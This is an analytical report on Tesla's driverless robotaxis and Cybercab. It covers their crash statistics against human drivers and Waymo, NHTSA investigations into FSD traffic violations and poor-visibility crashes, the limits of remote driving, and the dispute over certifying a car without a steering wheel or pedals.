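A robotaxi is also often empty, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can be hurt. In Jang's data, 52 per cent of driverless cars had no passenger when they crashed. If half of all injury crashes hurt only people inside the car in question, and the robotaxi is empty half the time, the expected number of injury crashes would drop by a quarter, from nine to just under seven. A clean record would still be unlikely to occur by chance. The injuries avoided because cars are empty are a benefit to the public, but they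 are not evidence of better driving.

Tesla's driverless cars have probably injured people less often than human drivers would have on the same streets. If human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and Tesla's cars had none, one can be 95 per cent confident that the reduction is at least two-thirds. If Tesla's cars had one, the reduction is at least 47 per cent at the same confidence level. The airbag result is weaker. Human drivers would have had only four airbag crashes, and a fleet no safer than they are would have none about 2 per cent of the time.

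Even 10 million miles provide almost no evidence about the cars' fatality rate. American drivers would average about 0.1 deaths over that distance, and a fleet ten times as deadly would still have a more than one in three chance of driving that far without killing anyone. A record without deaths would begin to be meaningful evidence of safety at 275 million miles. At its early December pace of 230,000 miles a day, Tesla would need more than three years to drive that far, and its software will have changed many times by then.

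### Why the crash filings make poor crash rates

Many articles have used the same filings to argue that Tesla's robotaxis are much worse than human drivers. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) put the total at 14 crashes in about eight months, as of February 2026. Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by those 14 crashes to get one crash per 57,000 miles. That is roughly four times the human crash rate in Tesla's own statistics (one per 229,000 miles) and eight times the rate in NHTSA's (one per 500,000).

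The comparison fails because the crash figures for robotaxis and human drivers include different things. Tesla has to report even very slight contacts, such as one with an SUV at 0.4 mph that Loynds found in the filings. A human driver probably wouldn't report a contact that gentle to the police. Tesla's own figure for human drivers also excludes such contacts, because they fall below its threshold for a minor collision. A smaller problem is that Fortune's estimate uses only paid miles, although robotaxis also crash on the way to their next passenger.

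Jang collected 2,450 crashes that companies had reported under the Standing General Order and used a language model to identify, from the descriptions, those that a reasonable person would have had to report to the police. These made up 19 per cent of the total, or 26 per cent with the doubtful cases included. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, had found a share of about 22 per cent for a narrower set of crashes.

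If the same shares apply to Tesla's 24 driverless crashes, about five or six of them were serious enough to report to the police. That is one per 330,000 to 430,000 miles. After adjusting for the fact that most crashes involve two vehicles, the average human-driven vehicle is in a police-reported crash about every 280,000 miles, and more often in a city. On these rough figures, Tesla's driverless cars do at least as well as human drivers. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because most of the driverless crashes Jang studied were Waymo's, and Tesla's may be more or less serious. Even so, it largely undermines the claim that the robotaxis are several times worse than human drivers.

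Jang found that counting only severe crashes, such as those after which a vehicle needed towing, can also be misleading. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159. The automated car is usually stationary when the other vehicle hits it, so damage cannot explain the difference. Companies tow an automated car whenever it can't drive itself away, even if it has lost only a sensor.

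The descriptions have their own bias, since the company that operates the car writes them. Jang checked 26 crashes in which the damage recorded on NHTSA's form indicated that the automated car had run into the other vehicle. His language model identified only seven of them from the companies' descriptions. Some descriptions also omitted an injury that the company had entered elsewhere on the form. Tesla's account of a crash is therefore better evidence of what happened than of who caused it.

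### Waymo's longer record

Tesla is catching up with Waymo in mileage. In the week ending 18 October, its driverless cars covered 438,000 miles in Austin, where Waymo had averaged 406,000 a week in the spring. Musk said it "was never a real contest". Lambert objected that the comparison used Tesla's best week and an old average for Waymo, in a single city. Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, seven times as many as Tesla drove in that October week. By early December, Tesla was driving about 1.6 million miles a week.

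Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 27 times Tesla's December total, and it has published several detailed comparisons with human drivers. In the one covering 220 million miles to the end of March, Waymo (2026) reported 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. It also reported 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury and 82 per cent fewer with an airbag deployment, regardless of fault. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported that Waymo had raised the figure for serious crashes to 95 per cent by September.

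The extra miles make these results far more precise. At the rate Tesla uses for human drivers, people would have had about 640 injury crashes over 220 million miles. An 82 per cent reduction would leave around 115, which is enough to compare cities or types of crash. Tesla has had either one injury crash or none, which is too few for such comparisons.

Tesla's record is nevertheless consistent with its cars being as safe as Waymo's. With the same 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes as Waymo, Tesla would be expected to have between one and two in 3.1 million miles, with a one in five chance of none. The record is also consistent with Tesla's cars being somewhat worse or somewhat better than Waymo's. There is no statistical support yet for claims that Tesla has overtaken Waymo on safety or that it is far behind.

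Waymo's figures come from the company itself, so outside work is valuable. According to Jang, Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS found in 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. To make the comparison fair, they first excluded the trivial crashes in Waymo's filings. They relied on Waymo for its mileage and crash descriptions, but decided for themselves which crashes to count.

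A 68 per cent reduction is smaller than the 82 per cent Waymo reports for injuries, but the two are compatible. A robotaxi can avoid speeding through a junction but can't do much about a distracted driver who bumps it from behind at a red light, so minor crashes should fall less than serious ones. Waymo's earlier research, by Kusano and colleagues, found the same pattern over the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles, with 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries but only 55 per cent fewer that the police recorded.

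Jang's own results agree with this. Among rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. These results mostly describe Waymo, which accounted for 79 per cent of the driverless crashes in the comparison. Tesla's collisions with poles, dumpsters and kerbs suggest that its cars may be less reliable around fixed objects, though most of these crashes were too minor to have counted in Jang's analysis.

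Tesla's driverless cars have now driven farther than Waymo's had for that first study by Kusano and colleagues, so outsiders could soon do a similar study of Tesla's. They would need Tesla's driverless mileage by city and month and a usable description of each crash. A breakdown by crash type would require more mileage, since Waymo published its own only at 56.7 million miles.

Insurance claims would provide a check that depends less on what Tesla chooses to report, because someone hurt by a robotaxi will file a claim whether or not the company considers the incident notable. In 2024 Di Lillo and colleagues compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers from the same postcodes, and also found large reductions. Claims take months to arrive and mostly cover crashes where the company may be at fault, so they would miss some that the filings include. But they could show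 whether Tesla's count of zero injuries is accurate.

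## What keeping or removing the steering wheel shows

The presence or absence of a steering wheel is weaker evidence about Tesla's self-driving software than it seems. Anyone can see at once whether a car has a wheel, while a crash record takes years to build up. People may therefore infer that the software still fails because Tesla fits a wheel in its customers' cars, or that it is ready because the Cybercab has none.

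### What a steering wheel is for

In a customer's Tesla, the driver uses the wheel to take over when FSD (Supervised) makes a mistake. The wheel also has uses that don't depend on how good the software is. If a car gets stuck, an employee can get in and drive it away. US safety rules were originally written for cars with human drivers, so a car with ordinary controls is easier to certify. Private buyers want to drive in places where the software doesn't work or isn't allowed, and a car that works without its maker's support is easier to sell second-hand.

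Waymo converts ordinary passenger cars into robotaxis and leaves their steering wheels in, but the cars run without human drivers. Tesla's Model Y robotaxis also make driverless trips with their steering wheels in place.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a sense of how little the wheel reveals. Call a car *ready* if it can drive safely without a supervisor. Then

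odds that it is ready, given a wheel = odds before × P(wheel | ready) / P(wheel | not ready)

Suppose a car is initially as likely to be ready as not, every car that isn't ready has a wheel, and nine in ten ready cars have one too. Seeing the wheel then lowers the probability that the car is ready from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the change will be small as long as most driverless cars keep their wheels.

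The evidence about customers' cars is much better. Tesla told investors in a footnote to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that FSD (Supervised) requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". A customer's Model Y and a Model Y robotaxi may have identical steering wheels, but the customer's car relies on the driver as its fallback.

### Red lights and oncoming lanes

Two NHTSA investigations describe the mistakes that this person has to catch. The first, which began in October 2025, concerns traffic violations and covers about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths.

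Most of the reports fall into two groups. In one, the car entered a junction against a red light, and six of these cases ended in a collision with other vehicles. Some cars had stopped for the light and then set off before it changed. In the other, the car moved into an oncoming lane, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn into a road the wrong way. In 11 reports, cars also went straight on from a turning lane or turned from a straight-ahead lane.

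Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault in how the system interpreted that junction. NHTSA says Tesla has since acted on the problem there, but that does not show that the software now interprets similar junctions correctly.

By December 2025 the total had risen to 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash-order filings and four media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for a second-by-second account of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It also asked whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. The answer would help outsiders estimate how many of the software's mistakes drivers can prevent, which Tesla's published crash rates do not show. The request also added violations at railway crossings to the list.

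The eighty federal reports are a poor measure of how often the software breaks the law, because a driver who brakes in time has little reason to file a complaint. The number is small for a fleet that drives billions of miles a year, but Tesla's own European route tests recorded hundreds of failures at traffic lights, which suggests that the reports cover a small part of the problem.

Tesla was due to reply by 19 January 2026. NHTSA (2026) granted it a partial extension into late February, after Tesla pointed out that the holidays had taken up about two weeks. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla then asked for and received more time. The investigation still appears to be a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage, in which the agency decides whether a possible defect deserves closer study.

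### Glare, fog and dust

The second investigation concerns what happens when the camera view is poor. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, and its cars now have a *degradation detection system*, software meant to detect a poor camera view and warn the driver, who then has to take over. If the software fails to detect the problem, the driver may get no warning.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system failed to recognise the conditions or gave an alert only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more similar crashes, and in each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

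Even a working steering wheel and pedals are of little use if the driver is warned too late. At 70 miles per hour a car covers about 31 metres a second, so if the driver needs two and a half seconds to look up, understand the danger and start braking, the car will travel nearly 80 metres before it begins to slow.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. In April 2025 Tesla said it had solved the problem of glare with a new technique, "direct photon counting", which uses the raw light readings from the camera sensor. Almost a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released it or to which cars. The true number of crashes may be higher, because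 gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the stage that typically precedes a recall, though it can end without one. NHTSA (2026) said it would focus on whether the system detects poor visibility early enough for the driver to respond.

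The latest known step is a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In it, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. It asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, warn the driver and switch itself off, and how far it can detect objects in fog, smoke and direct sun. It also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Judging by the title, someone at Tesla may have seen a benefit in radar, which the company gave up, but a title is weak evidence of a document's contents.

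This investigation covers customers' cars, so it does not show that the robotaxis have the same fault. Such a fault would be more serious in a driverless car. A robotaxi in thick fog is supposed to stop because it has left its operating domain, but it can do so only if it detects that it can no longer see. If it fails to, a passenger or a remote employee would have to notice the problem, and the employee would be looking through the same cameras.

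### A driver who did not intervene

A steering wheel does not guarantee that the driver will step in when the system makes a mistake. In July 2025 a Tesla Model 3 in New Jersey ran a stop sign and hit a Honda that was turning left, killing the Honda's 82-year-old driver. Local reports treated the crash as human error, but Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched it to a federal filing in which Tesla had marked its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged".

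It is uncertain how much the software was to blame. The filing may refer to FSD or to the simpler Autopilot, which may not have been designed to stop at signs. The driver may also have intervened too late for a reason unrelated to the software. The car had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a licensed driver, but they did not prevent the death.

### What takes the wheel's place in a Cybercab

Removing the wheel looks like stronger evidence than keeping it, because a company that removes it too early ends up with a car nobody can drive. If companies never removed the wheel before a car was ready, a missing wheel would prove readiness. If they removed it from one in ten cars that were ready and one in 20 that weren't, a missing wheel would raise the probability of readiness from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent. How much the Cybercab's design proves therefore depends on how cautious Tesla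 is, which the design doesn't show.

Tesla has also limited its risk by choosing where and when the Cybercab operates and by having staff who can help when the car gets into difficulty. Arrangements like these have taken over the steering wheel's functions.

Suppose a Cybercab turns into a narrow street and finds a removal van blocking it, with another car waiting behind. The Cybercab has to stop safely by itself. An employee may then use remote assistance to suggest a path, such as over a dropped kerb. If the car still can't proceed, the employee may switch to remote driving and reverse it out. If that fails, or the connection is poor, Tesla has to send someone to the scene.

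Each step is slower than the one before. When an employee finally reaches a Model Y, they can sit down and drive it. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls, which leaves open whether staff can plug in temporary ones. If they can't, they would need to control it electronically or tow it.

### The limits of remote driving

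Remote driving is no substitute for a supervising driver, partly because camera images take time to reach the operator and commands take time to travel back. If the round trip takes a quarter of a second, a car at 30 miles per hour moves 3.4 metres before a command takes effect, on top of the distance it covers while the operator is reacting. At 5 miles per hour, it moves just over half a metre. The delay also varies, which makes steering harder because the operator may correct an error that an earlier command has already corrected.

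The connection may also drop out, for example in a car park or between tall buildings. The car then has to detect the loss and stop without help, so a remote driver cannot be the only fallback. Tesla's robotaxis are designed to pull over when this happens. In a storm or a power cut, the mobile network may fail at the same time as the traffic lights, when many cars are likely to need help at once.

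An operator also has a narrower view than someone in the driver's seat. Cameras can miss a low post close to the bumper, and a flat image makes it hard to judge a gap of a few centimetres. The operator can't lean out of the window, feel a tyre touch the kerb or easily hear a bystander shout. Extra cameras and distance warnings would help but would not remove the delay.

These limits are manageable at walking pace. At ordinary speeds, an operator would have to be watching the car before anything went wrong, which would require one employee for every car on the road. Remote driving is therefore useful for recovering a stopped car but of little use when a car is about to run a red light.

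Remote driving has caused crashes even at low speeds. Motorhead found five robotaxi crash reports in which a remote operator was driving, and considers Tesla at fault in all of them. In four, the robotaxi had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. The fifth report gives no reason for the takeover. Three of the crashes happened after Tesla began removing safety monitors in January 2026.

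Motorhead found no similar crash among more than 2,700 reports filed since 2021 by Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The five crashes make up about one in nine of Tesla's robotaxi reports, and at that rate Waymo and Zoox would have had about 300. The gap is too large to be chance, but it may reflect how the companies recover their cars more than how often the cars get stuck. A company whose remote staff only give advice won't have remote-driving crashes, though its cars may block the road for longer.

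The reports do not include how far Tesla's operators drive, so nobody outside the company can calculate their crash rate, but it could be very high. The driverless fleet covered nearly 2 million miles through September. If operators drove one mile in every thousand, or about 2,000 miles, their three crashes would work out to about one every 670 miles. The software would have had roughly one crash per 95,000 miles over the same period. The comparison is unfair to the operators, who take over in the tightest places, but it suggests that remote recovery should have its own safety figures.

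These crashes are weak evidence against Tesla's Level 4 label, because at least some of the cars had already stopped when the operator took over, and moving a stopped car is not part of the fallback. The fifth crash could be stronger evidence if the operator took over while the car was moving, but the report is unclear on this.

### Stuck cars and private owners

At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said that the company's staff were moving stuck Cybercabs remotely, and that software to let owners do this was unfinished. He also said that Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Tesla had opened invitation-only orders in November, at $29,990.

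If a Model Y's software fails to drive the car out of a flooded car park, the owner can take the wheel. A Cybercab owner would have to call Tesla and wait, perhaps while blocking someone else's exit. Tesla would also need enough staff to handle many stuck cars at once. If 200 cars stopped during a power cut and Tesla had 20 operators, each taking ten minutes per car, the last cars would wait an hour and a half before anyone began to move them.

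A more basic difficulty, according to Dow (2026) in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, is that customers may receive Cybercabs before they can use them. Tesla told investors in October that it hoped to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, but did not expect unsupervised driving in customers' cars until the middle of 2027. Owners can drive a Model Y themselves in the meantime, but a Cybercab would be useful only if Tesla activated its driverless software or ran the car as part of the Robotaxi service.

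On the October call Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice-president of vehicle engineering, said the company would start small and learn how ownership and fleet management work for autonomous cars. That is a reasonable way to introduce the cars, but it means Tesla will deliver the first ones before it knows how owners will manage.

Tesla owners can already move their cars by phone with "Actually Smart Summon", which brings a car a short distance across a car park or private land. NHTSA investigated the feature in nearly 2.6 million vehicles and closed the case in April 2026. The agency had reports of about 100 crashes, which caused no injuries and mostly minor damage, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

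This suggests that owners could recover a Cybercab from a car park without much danger to people, though with some dented bumpers. It is weaker evidence about a car stuck in a busy lane, where Summon is not meant to work. An owner whose car gets into trouble on Summon can also walk over and drive it.

### Where the robotaxis do not go

A company can keep its cars away from many difficult situations. In September 2026 a passenger took a Cybercab from a supermarket in north Austin to the Domain, a shopping district in the same part of the city. The trip normally takes about ten minutes by motorway, but the Cybercab went far south through East Austin and took 70 minutes (Lambert, *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, 2026).

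Tesla's robotaxis did not use Austin's motorways at the time, and other riders said the cars also avoided level crossings. The Cybercab apparently followed the railway line until it found a bridge. Tesla has not confirmed this explanation, but it fits the route, and the passenger agreed with it. He paid about $20, close to the usual market price. The app had shown him a price but no journey time. He could have ended the trip early and found another ride.

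If Tesla keeps its robotaxis off level crossings, it has good reason. In September 2025 NHTSA confirmed that it had raised failures at crossings with Tesla. Two months earlier, a safety monitor in Austin had dealt with the same kind of failure by stopping a robotaxi as a train approached. Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) summarises an NBC investigation in which six FSD users described such problems and four supplied videos. NBC found seven more videos online. Avoiding crossings protects passengers, but it doesn't show that the software can now handle crossings.

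The Robotaxi service has been narrower than the operating domain Tesla claims for the Model Y. It excluded motorways in mid-September and still closed from midnight to 6 a.m. in October. It is unclear whether Tesla had lifted either limit by December. A Cybercab appeared on Interstate 280 in California in September, and a supervised one was in a crash at 53 miles per hour. Tesla is therefore at least testing the car on fast roads, but neither event shows that passengers can take a driverless Tesla on a motorway.

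Such limits are normal for a Level 4 system, but they reduce what the missing wheel shows. A company that removes the wheel from a car that avoids motorways, late nights and railway lines is claiming much less about the car's abilities than one that removes it from a car meant to go anywhere.

Driving only on city streets has its own risks. In September NHTSA received a petition alleging that driverless Model Ys and Cybercabs break the speed limit in active school zones, where a lower limit applies at certain times. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records four incidents, none of which led to a crash. On 9 October the agency began assessing whether the petition justifies a full investigation. A few videos cannot show how common the speeding is, but temporary speed limits are routine in city driving, and a robotaxi has to obey them without a prompt.

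### Which failures a wheel could fix

Whether a steering wheel would help depends mostly on how much time there is to react and whether someone is already watching the road. The table assumes the car has working controls and the person can drive.

| Failure | Passenger who is not watching the road | Driver who is watching |
|---|---|---|
| Car is stuck after stopping safely | Can fix it | Can fix it |
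| Car takes a long detour to avoid a motorway | Can fix it | Can fix it |
| Car speeds in a school zone | Unlikely to notice | Can fix it |
| Car sets off against a red light | Too late | Usually can fix it |
| Car swerves suddenly into an oncoming lane | Too late | Sometimes too late |
| Car misses a vehicle ahead in glare or fog | Too late | Can fix it only if the driver sees the vehicle in time |
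| Another driver hits the car from behind at a red light | Cannot fix it | Cannot fix it |

A steering wheel would help an ordinary passenger when the car gets stuck or takes a long detour, because the passenger has time to put down a phone and work out what to do. These failures waste time and block traffic, but they rarely hurt anyone if the car has stopped in a sensible place. But a wheel could save a life if the car were stranded on a railway line or in a fast lane.

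Preventing most of the failures in NHTSA's traffic-law investigation requires an alert driver. At 30 miles per hour, a passenger who takes five seconds to look up and reach the controls will have travelled 67 metres, far enough to cross most junctions. A steering wheel would do almost nothing to stop the car running a red light if the person behind it were reading or asleep. The danger comes from removing the supervisor, which Tesla also does in its Model Y robotaxis, even though they have steering wheels.

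Some mistakes leave even an attentive driver too little time to react. NHTSA noted that in some reported incidents FSD changed into an oncoming lane, giving the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene. In fog, the driver may see no better than the cameras. Whether or not it has a wheel, the car has to avoid these failures itself, with better sensors or by slowing down early. Backup steering and brakes would not help, because they would carry out the same bad decision.

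A steering wheel can also be dangerous in a taxi. Passengers may be drunk, or children travelling with an adult, and someone who grabs the wheel in alarm could turn a safe manoeuvre into a crash. Removing the wheel prevents this. The main drawback of the Cybercab's design is that it takes away the simplest way to recover the car, which will matter more if Tesla sells the car to people who live far from its staff.

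### The Cybercab with a steering wheel

Tesla built Cybercabs with controls. In spring 2026, Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* reported that a version with a steering wheel and pedals was due in the second quarter, and that Musk had called it "necessary to achieve a smooth production ramp-up". According to Tesla North, Tesla could register and use this version more widely while the rules for cars without controls were still developing.

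Musk's explanation concerns manufacturing, so building a version with a steering wheel does not in itself amount to admitting that the software had failed. Tesla can start production while the software or the paperwork is unfinished, and use human drivers to put the cars into service. But if it had been certain that it could put every car into driverless service immediately, it would have had less need for cars that people can drive.

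Supervised Cybercabs with controls later appeared on the road, including the four in the early crash reports. Tesla was therefore still testing the Cybercab with supervising drivers in new cities while it carried passengers without them in Austin.

Tesla does not appear to have put the version with controls on general sale. The car it offered to invited buyers in November and discussed at the December shareholder meeting has no steering wheel. The version with controls seems to have become a test and transition vehicle, although Tesla has not said how many it built or whether it will convert them.

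## Whether a car without controls meets US safety rules

Cybercabs with a steering wheel and pedals raise no special difficulty under the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the rules for every new car in the United States, but it is much less clear whether a Cybercab without these controls can meet them. American carmakers certify their own cars, so Tesla itself decided that the version without controls complies. NHTSA, which writes the standards, has been investigating that decision since September 2026.

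### How carmakers certify their own cars

In the United States, the manufacturer decides whether a car complies with safety rules and attaches a certification label, whereas in Europe an authority has to approve a new model before the maker can sell it. The US manufacturer does not have to send NHTSA any evidence, as Zoox (2022) pointed out when defending the certification of its own robotaxi. NHTSA investigates later if a certified car appears to break the rules. The Cybercab's label is on the "driver's" side door pillar, according to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide*.

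Tesla therefore followed the normal procedure and certified the car itself. Stan (2026) makes this point in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* and says the dispute is over the limits of that procedure. The law bans making or selling cars that don't comply with the safety rules. It also bans a company from certifying a car if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. If a careful company certifies a car by mistake, it may not have broken the ban on false certification, but the car still doesn't comply.

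Most of the standards work the same way with or without a driver. Zoox tested its robotaxi, which also has no steering wheel or pedals, against 27 standards. It could use NHTSA's published test procedures unchanged for 20 of them and with minor adjustments for four. The other three needed a new way of applying the controls.

### Standards written for a human driver

The difficulty comes from a few standards that specify equipment for a person to use. The clearest example is FMVSS 135, on brakes: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." The Cybercab has no pedal. FMVSS 111, on rear visibility, covers mirrors, and the Cybercab has cameras instead. FMVSS 108, on lights, includes a turn signal that cancels itself when the steering wheel rotates, and the Cybercab has no steering wheel.

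These rules are meant to ensure that a driver can stop the car, see what is behind it and avoid leaving an indicator flashing after a turn. Software can do all three without the equipment the rules require. The legal question is whether a car meets a standard if it achieves the standard's purpose in another way.

### How Zoox ended up with an exemption

Tesla says its car without controls meets US safety rules, a claim Zoox made earlier about its own robotaxi. Zoox certified the vehicle in June 2022, and that September NHTSA ordered it to explain the basis for doing so. The agency opened an audit in March 2023. Shepardson reported for Reuters that NHTSA wanted to know whether Zoox had relied on its own test procedures or had treated some standards as "inapplicable".

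NHTSA inspected two of the cars and in December 2024 sent Zoox a report listing "multiple apparent noncompliances", according to NHTSA's *Certification* (2025), the document that closed the audit. Zoox maintained that it had certified the cars in good faith, but in June 2025 it asked for an exemption.

NHTSA (2025) granted Zoox an exemption that August for demonstrations only, so Zoox could not keep any fares. Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that the cars met all the standards. It also had to give NHTSA monthly mileage figures for each car and report unplanned disengagements, attempts to reach a safe stop and lost connections lasting more than 15 seconds. If a car stood in a traffic lane for over two minutes and needed outside help, Zoox had five working days to report it.

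Zoox's second exemption, for commercial use, took effect on 31 July 2026 and runs for two years. It covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors, lights and windscreen wipers. NHTSA (2026) granted it because full compliance would have prevented Zoox from selling a car that is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. The agency will authorise Zoox's operations in stages as the technology matures. Carscoops (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Zoox must also base its remote operators in the United States and publish a map of where its cars run.

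The exemption allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 cars a year. The same limit would cover Tesla's present fleet of Cybercabs, which NHTSA puts at about 1,000, but would be far too low for the millions Tesla plans to build. An exemption for Tesla would also bring conditions like Zoox's, including regular reports on safe stops and lost connections. Tesla already has to report robotaxi crashes, but NHTSA would learn much more from these reports about how the cars perform between crashes.

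### The argument for Tesla's reading

Tesla has not published its legal reasoning. The fullest public version of the argument for compliance is Zoox's 2022 reply to NHTSA. It starts from the Safety Act of 1966, which defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for *performance*. Zoox argues that NHTSA may therefore require a car to stop within a certain distance, but should not dictate which part of the driver's body starts the braking. If a standard appears to require a particular control, Zoox says, a manufacturer should read it in light of the safety need behind it.

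Zoox also cited cases in which NHTSA had interpreted its own rules flexibly. One standard prohibited the engine starter from working while the car was in a drive gear, which a hybrid would violate every time its engine restarted at a green light. In 1999 NHTSA decided that the rule applied only when the driver operated the starter, and said it would update the wording later. In 2016 it accepted that a rule requiring the brake "to be depressed" allowed the car to apply the brake itself.

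The 1999 case is especially useful to Tesla because NHTSA accepted a new design before rewriting the rule. NHTSA is now rewriting the brake and mirror rules, so Tesla can argue that the agency should accept its design before the new rules are finished.

The last part of Zoox's argument concerns testing. NHTSA said in 2020 that a manufacturer using reasonable care may certify a car even if the agency cannot run its usual test on that design. A Cybercab's brakes can therefore be tested with an electronic command instead of a foot. In its later *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox added that NHTSA had already accepted that a car needs no driver's seat and can lack at least some manual controls. Zoox argued that this left the remaining requirements ambiguous.

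### The argument for NHTSA's reading

The best argument that a car without controls doesn't meet the rules is the wording of the brake standard. A machine can "depress" a brake, but the phrase "by means of a foot control" specifies the control itself. Manufacturers are free to choose a different test, but that doesn't help much because they must still show that the car has whatever the standard requires.

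In the earlier cases, NHTSA interpreted a rule flexibly. When Zoox suggested that the agency do so again, NHTSA said the car could be allowed only with an exemption. According to Zoox's letter, the agency considers hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors to be required even in a car that only software can drive.

NHTSA's plan to change the rules also counts against Tesla. The agency describes its brake proposal as removing a requirement, which implies that the requirement applies today. Tesla could reply that regulators sometimes amend a rule only to clarify it, but NHTSA has said that "existing standards remain in force" until the new rules are finished.

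NHTSA's reading of the brake pedal rule seems stronger than Tesla's. Tesla has a good case that the rule is out of date, but that is mainly a reason to change it or grant an exemption. A court could still prefer Tesla's reading, and neither company's dispute appears to have led to a ruling.

### Why the Zoox decision may help Tesla

In granting the commercial exemption, NHTSA wrote that "there are no performance requirements" for an automated system that replaces a human driver. It added that it had no authority to demand better driving when deciding on an exemption. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* quotes Rob Grant, a former executive at the self-driving companies Cruise and Aurora, who thinks this will help Tesla certify the Cybercab. Critics have long attacked Tesla's reliance on cameras, but NHTSA has now stated that driving quality is not central to meeting the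 standards.

This probably protects Tesla from one objection, but not from the one about the pedal. The decision hurts Tesla on that point because NHTSA considers that the brake and mirror standards apply to cars without drivers, which is why Zoox needed an exemption from them.

The decision may help Tesla more if the dispute turns to penalties. NHTSA has accepted that a car without a pedal or mirrors can be at least as safe overall as one that has them. The agency would find it awkward to argue that the same omissions make a Cybercab dangerous, although it accepted the safety of Zoox's car only after examining Zoox's evidence.

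### Audit AQ26002

NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab (AQ26002) on 3 September 2026, the day the car entered commercial service. The agency is examining the data and process behind Tesla's certification of the car, including how much Tesla relied on treating some safety standards as not applicable.

A week later the agency issued a Special Order requiring Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. According to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026), failure to answer fully and truthfully could cost the company up to $139 million. In Request 10, the agency asks which standards Tesla believes do not apply to a car with no human driver.

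Another question in the order is whether Tesla used temporary controls to certify the car. If engineers connected a brake pedal for the tests and removed it before the car carried passengers, the car on the road would lack the part used to meet the standard. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, notes that this could conflict with rules against disabling required safety equipment.

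The original deadline was 30 September. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. The public version of Tesla's reply contains a single sentence, stating that the whole file is confidential business information. Zoox also withheld many of its answers in 2022 but left its legal argument public. Tesla may have good reason to protect engineering data, but it is less clear why its interpretation of a public rule should be secret.

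NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December. The Zoox case took almost three years from the first order to the end of the audit, and at that pace the Cybercab audit would last until the summer of 2029. NHTSA may move faster this time because it has already worked through the same questions. It also has more reason to hurry, since Tesla has about 1,000 cars and has begun taking orders, while Zoox had 64 cars in its audit and wasn't selling them.

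### What NHTSA could order

If NHTSA decides that the Cybercab does not comply, the Safety Act allows it to order a recall. Tesla would have to notify owners and then repair, replace or buy back the cars at its own expense. The agency can also seek fines, and the government can ask a court to stop further sales. Tesla could contest the decision, first with NHTSA and then in court.

A halt to production and sales would do Tesla much more damage than a recall of the existing cars, which would be manageable because Tesla owns nearly all of them. Tesla might be able to add controls to those cars, since it has already built a version that has them. It could also ask NHTSA to excuse it from a recall by arguing that the violation has no real effect on safety, and the Zoox decision would help support that argument.

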